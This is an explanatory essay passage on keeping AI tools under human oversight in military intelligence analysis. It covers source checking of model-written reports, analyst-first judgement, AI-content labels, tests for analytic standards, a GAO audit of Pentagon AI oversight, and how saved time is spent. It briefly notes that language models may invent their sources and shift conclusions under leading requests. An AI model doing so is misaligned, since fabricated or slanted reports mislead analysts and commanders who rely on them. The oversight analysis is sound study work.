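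In the reports examined for *DEER* (2025), only 62.5% of the checkable claims had a citation. At that rate, a report with 40 checkable claims would have 25 with citations and 15 without. If 15% of the citations failed, a reader who followed all 25 would find about four faults, but she would have to search for sources herself to check the other 15 claims.

Checking all 40 claims by hand, at two minutes each, would take 80 minutes. A model can do the first pass much faster and leave the analyst the claims with partial or no support, but it can misjudge a claim in the same way as the model that wrote it. Source checking also doesn't reveal what a report leaves out or whether the source itself is false. A sentence calling the Minab school a Guard facility would have passed, because the database supported it.

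### The analyst's judgement and a second source

An interface can ask for the analyst's own judgement before it displays the model's. She might look at a photograph and enter "truck, 60%" before seeing that the detector labelled the vehicle a launcher. She can then spend more time on cases where the two judgements disagree. This order gave better results under time pressure in the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, which used puzzles, and in those with baggage X-rays. Because these tasks differ from intelligence work, the results are poor evidence of how many errors the order would prevent there.

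Requiring analysts to record their own judgement before they see the model's answer takes time on every item. At two minutes each, 400 items would take more than 13 hours. Analysts may also type anything just to unlock the answer. A service could limit the requirement to items that might lead to an attack or to boarding a ship. When the model drafts a report, the analyst would have to read the main source documents before the draft, since a judgement based on the model's summary would not be her own.

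A second source can correct an error that the analyst and the model share. Suppose the probability that a ship is carrying weapons components is 70%. An independent source would support the claim in 80% of cases where it is true and in 10% of cases where it is false. If the source supports the claim, the odds rise eightfold and the probability becomes 95%. If it does not, the probability falls to 34%. Either result could change a commander's decision.

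Getting a second source may take minutes if a recent image is already on file, or days if someone has to question an informant. Analysts have to check where the second report came from before they count it as confirmation, which is faster if each report lists its original sources.

### Labels and analytic standards

The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship discovered late that AI had helped to write the report. If each AI-written passage had been labelled, they would have known from the start. The label would be more useful if it also listed the model, the prompt and the documents the model had received, because a reviewer could then spot a leading question or see that no one had supplied the manifest.

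Software should add this record automatically, because Herdagdelen and colleagues found that people seldom report a model's influence themselves. This would take analysts almost no time. But the case for labels is based on incidents like the one involving the ship, not on tests that compare error rates with and without labels. If most passages are labeled, the labels no longer help reviewers decide where to look. Analysts also rewrite drafts, and an edited paragraph may still make the model's claim in different words.

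American analysts already work under Directive 203. In a text published by Air University, intelligence staff of the Air Force's 55th Wing ask how to verify that a language model complies with it, but they propose no test. They name three standards: objectivity, independence from political considerations, and traceability to sources. They point out that a model can produce different outputs from the same input and may invent its sources, and they argue that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved this way.

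Methods from other research could supply parts of one.

- *Traceability:* Take a random sample of claims and count how many have full support in the cited source. If 285 of 300 do, the share is 95%, and the true figure is plausibly between 92 and 97%.
- *Objectivity:* Give the model the same documents with a neutral and a leading request, and measure how far its conclusion moves, as Allen and Peterson did with hospital prices.
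- *Political independence:* State different policy preferences for the reader, or swap the names of two countries in an invented case, and see whether the assessment changes.

Repeating each test would show how much of the change is random. A model could pass all three tests and still omit an important warning, so testers would also need documents for which they already know what a good summary should include. Passing would show that a model usually meets the standards on material like the test set, but an analyst would still have to check each report before anyone acts on it.

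### What to check first

When analysts cannot check everything, they can rank items by how much harm each minute of checking is likely to prevent:

priority = probability of error × harm if wrong / minutes needed

Suppose an analyst has 20 minutes and five items. The harms are in arbitrary units.

| Item | Probability of error | Harm | Expected harm | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
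| Date of a convoy's departure | 10% | 120 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Strike target with an old record | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Translation of an officer's order | 20% | 100 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Claim about a ship's cargo | 30% | 200 | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Background paragraph | 50% | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

Checking the first three items takes 17 minutes and removes 82 units of expected harm. Starting with the ship's cargo, which has the greatest expected harm, would take all 20 minutes and remove only 60 units. Starting with the background paragraph, because it is most likely to be wrong, would take four minutes and remove 2 units.

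The calculation assumes that a check always exposes an error if there is one. If the check could miss the error, its priority also has to include the chance of finding it. For the strike target, rereading the old record might have almost no chance of exposing the error, so its priority would be close to zero even if it took only a minute. A ten-minute comparison with a recent image could still be worth doing first.

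The rule can also favour several short checks over a long one that matters more, so the analyst should see whether a different combination fits the time better. If she can postpone the decision about the ship, the cargo check can wait. The probabilities are reliable only if the model is well calibrated, and the harms are judgements that commanders should make in advance, because 20 minutes leaves little time to debate them. The ranking also excludes threats that a model left out. To find those, a service has to reserve some time for checking random samples of discarded material.

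### The audit of ten Pentagon projects

Thresholds and filters need people to test them before use and notice when they stop working. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how the Pentagon organises such oversight through its approach to "Responsible AI". This approach is supposed to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, and thereby speed their adoption. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for it, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work.

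GAO auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives their main answers.

| Question | Answers from ten projects |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Would someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
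| Did any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Had the office taken at least one step on governance? | 10 yes |

Finding risks is part of the job, so the six offices that had identified some are not necessarily worse run than the others. The four that had found none may have had safer or less advanced projects, or may not have looked hard enough. The three "don't know" answers on monitoring are more worrying, since a change of terrain or season can reduce a model's accuracy without lowering its scores. Monitoring is also hard for organisations that try it. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology found in March 2026 that scattered logs and a shortage of specialists hinder it, and that gradual losses of performance are difficult to detect.

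The survey does not measure how often the ten systems err. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. Respondents answered between June and August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy, and some projects were at an early stage. The tenets are not binding. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described their source as a memo, not a department instruction.

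The findings on staff apply to the whole department. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 lines of work remained unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council where parts of the department discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of the ten components said more collaboration might have eased difficulties they faced during that gap.

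GAO recommended that the department define the council's duties and meeting schedule and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of rapid adoption argue that faster processing gives people more time to think, as Captain Hetrick said of his team's reporting tool. They also argue that people still make the final decision, and the CIA's Michael Ellis has given an assurance of this. Defense Secretary Hegseth adds that rivals will not wait. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, he called staffing and committee cycles of months and years "unacceptable".

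Critics expect the saved time to be used to produce more. Veteran officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure to produce intelligence quickly. In a letter to the Pentagon on 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons said recent events had raised their concern that agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of "effective governance", Military Times reports.

The same tool can lead to either outcome. Suppose an analyst works eight hours a day and takes 40 minutes to draft a report and 20 to check it, and AI cuts drafting to 10 minutes. Suppose also that 5% of drafts contain a serious error, and that a 10-minute check catches 60% of errors, a 20-minute check 80% and a 50-minute check 90%.

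| Situation | Reports a day | Minutes of checking per report | Errors missed in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8 | 20 | 1.6 |
| With AI, same output | 8 | 50 | 0.8 |
| With AI, same checking time | 16 | 20 | 3.2 |
| With AI, triple output | 24 | 10 | 9.6 |

The tool halves the number of missed errors if managers keep output constant, but multiplies that number by six if they demand three times as many reports. A service may still prefer the larger output if the extra reports reveal threats it would otherwise miss.

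There is good evidence that AI can save time on particular tasks, but much less evidence about how staff use that time. Analysts cited by Fortune (2026) say AI saves workers up to an hour a day, but productivity has risen little or not at all, which they attribute to low adoption. This gives little support to critics who say workers turn all the saved time into output, since productivity should then rise, but it doesn't establish that workers spend the time on better judgement. The figures also describe ordinary companies, where deadlines seldom depend on an enemy's actions.

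The war with Iran supports the critics more directly. Maven greatly sped up the preparation of target lists, but the time saved did not lead to a recent check of the school in Minab. Political leaders chose the scale of the attack, so the software did not force this outcome.

People also approved that strike, so a final human decision is a weak safeguard unless the people making it have the time and information to find an error. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that real human control requires testing, training and a thorough understanding of a system's limits. Services could gather better evidence on the dispute by recording how many items staff release and how many minutes they spend on each item's sources, both before and after the service introduces a tool.
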